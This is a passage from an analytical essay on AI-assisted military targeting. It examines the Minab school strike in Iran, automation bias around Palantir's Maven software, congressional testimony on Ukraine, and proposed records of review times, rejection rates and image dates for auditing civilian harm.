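The fourth failure bears most directly on AI. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of US reporting, includes Palantir's reply that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. If both accounts are accurate, some staff were relying on a check that Palantir says its software was never meant to perform. This is an unusual kind of automation bias, because people took the lack of a warning as a sign that the data were sound, rather than following wrong advice from the software.

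Others think AI had little to do with it. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because it could have compared satellite images or found the school through an internet search. People normally review targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike and can have software check the images for changes, but it is unclear whether anyone did so here. A former senior defence official told the Washington Post that the site had probably been on a target list for years, so Maven may not have selected it.

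Armed forces were making this kind of mistake long before Maven. In 1999, the CIA used outdated maps and gave the US military the wrong location for a Yugoslav arms agency, and an air strike hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, links Minab to a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people and a 2021 strike there that killed ten civilians. At Minab, the outdated label came from people, but trust in the software may explain why some of them did not check it.

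Speed was also a weak reason to skip the check on a fixed site, although the people and equipment in a naval base can move. Commanders could have postponed striking any fixed site flagged with a warning until the second day, or had software block the strike until someone opened a recent image. Jack Shanahan, Project Maven's first director, told the Washington Post that pressure to find more targets makes such checks more necessary.

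The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026, according to O'Connor. Cohen reports that the investigating officer submitted a report to Central Command in April. A US official said the delay was because the failures went back years and needed further examination. By early July, the military had also not ordered the last stage of its standard damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. The official said the inquiry replaced this stage, but one of Cohen's sources said the two could have happened together. Central Command has restricted access to what investigators learned from interviews, so officers still choosing targets in Iran may not have been able to learn from it.

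### Ukraine and the congressional hearing

Evidence from Ukraine is much thinner. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports on a hearing of a human rights commission in the US Congress on 16 September 2026. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, testified that AI had cut decision times in her country from hours to minutes. She said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," and doubted that a person supervising several systems could recognise a wrong recommendation and step in before it did harm.

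That worry is reasonable, but it does not show how often Ukrainian reviewers reject a target. One Ukrainian drone developer, quoted in Air Force Times, said that automatic targeting captures less than half of the available targets because the rest are camouflaged. This limitation concerns drone guidance more than decision support, but it gives Ukrainian units a practical reason to keep people searching the video themselves, whatever the units think about oversight.

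Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA testified that compressing the steps before a strike can make it hard to tell whether anyone exercised real judgement. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, testified that policymakers should ask whether anyone can audit a system's decisions afterwards.

### Records that would settle the question

The US military may currently be unable to carry out such an audit. In February 2024, a US air strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A senior official said at the time that the strikes had used AI, and the military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi unintentionally. When Airwars asked about the case, a spokesperson said the military could not tell whether specific strikes had relied on machine learning. If so, declassifying the records would not be enough, because nobody recorded which strikes used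 it.

Armed forces should therefore first record which software contributed to each target and what it did, such as detecting the object, ranking it or proposing the weapon. They should next record review time. The software could log when someone opened a target, which images and reports they looked at, and when they approved it. Time on screen is an imperfect measure of thought, but a log showing that nobody opened an image would be hard to explain away. To find out whether the time a tool saved went into checking, an armed force would compare review times before and after adopting it.

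Rejection rates are much more useful alongside review times. Suppose reviewers rejected 1% of the targets they looked at for less than a minute and 8% of those they studied for 20 minutes. That could mean quick reviews let bad targets through, or only that reviewers spent longer on doubtful cases. Assigning a random sample of targets to longer review would distinguish between these explanations. If reviewers rejected 8% of that sample as well, about seven in every hundred quick approvals were probably mistakes.

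To show how old the data was, the record should include the dates of the newest image in the database and the newest image that a person examined. A recent photograph of the school would not have helped if everyone relied on the old label. With this record, investigators could count how many of the targets struck on 28 February were based on information more than a year old, and how many of those had been flagged with a warning.

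Harm per strike is the hardest to measure, and in some places the public record is getting worse. US forces carried out at least 104 strikes in Somalia between January and the end of November 2026, but Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates last year (DeCamp, *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*, 2026). The Pentagon still has to report civilian harm to Congress each year, and in its latest report it accepted killing more than 140 civilians in two attacks in Yemen in 2025 (Airwars, *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes*, 2026). Airwars had counted at least 258 civilian deaths in that year's US campaign there, which hit more than 1,000 targets. A few strikes can evidently cause much of the harm, so averages alone would be misleading. The records should also show how many strikes harmed anyone and what went wrong in the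 worst of them.

Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards". The war in Iran has produced more than enough cases for such a check, since US forces struck more than 13,000 targets. Researchers would need nearly 700 strikes in each group they compared to reliably detect a rise from 1 in 7 strikes harming civilians to 1 in 5. The Somalia study had 217 in total. If the military kept the necessary records, it could compare targets that had short reviews with those that had long ones, or old images with recent ones, to see which strikes led to more civilian deaths.
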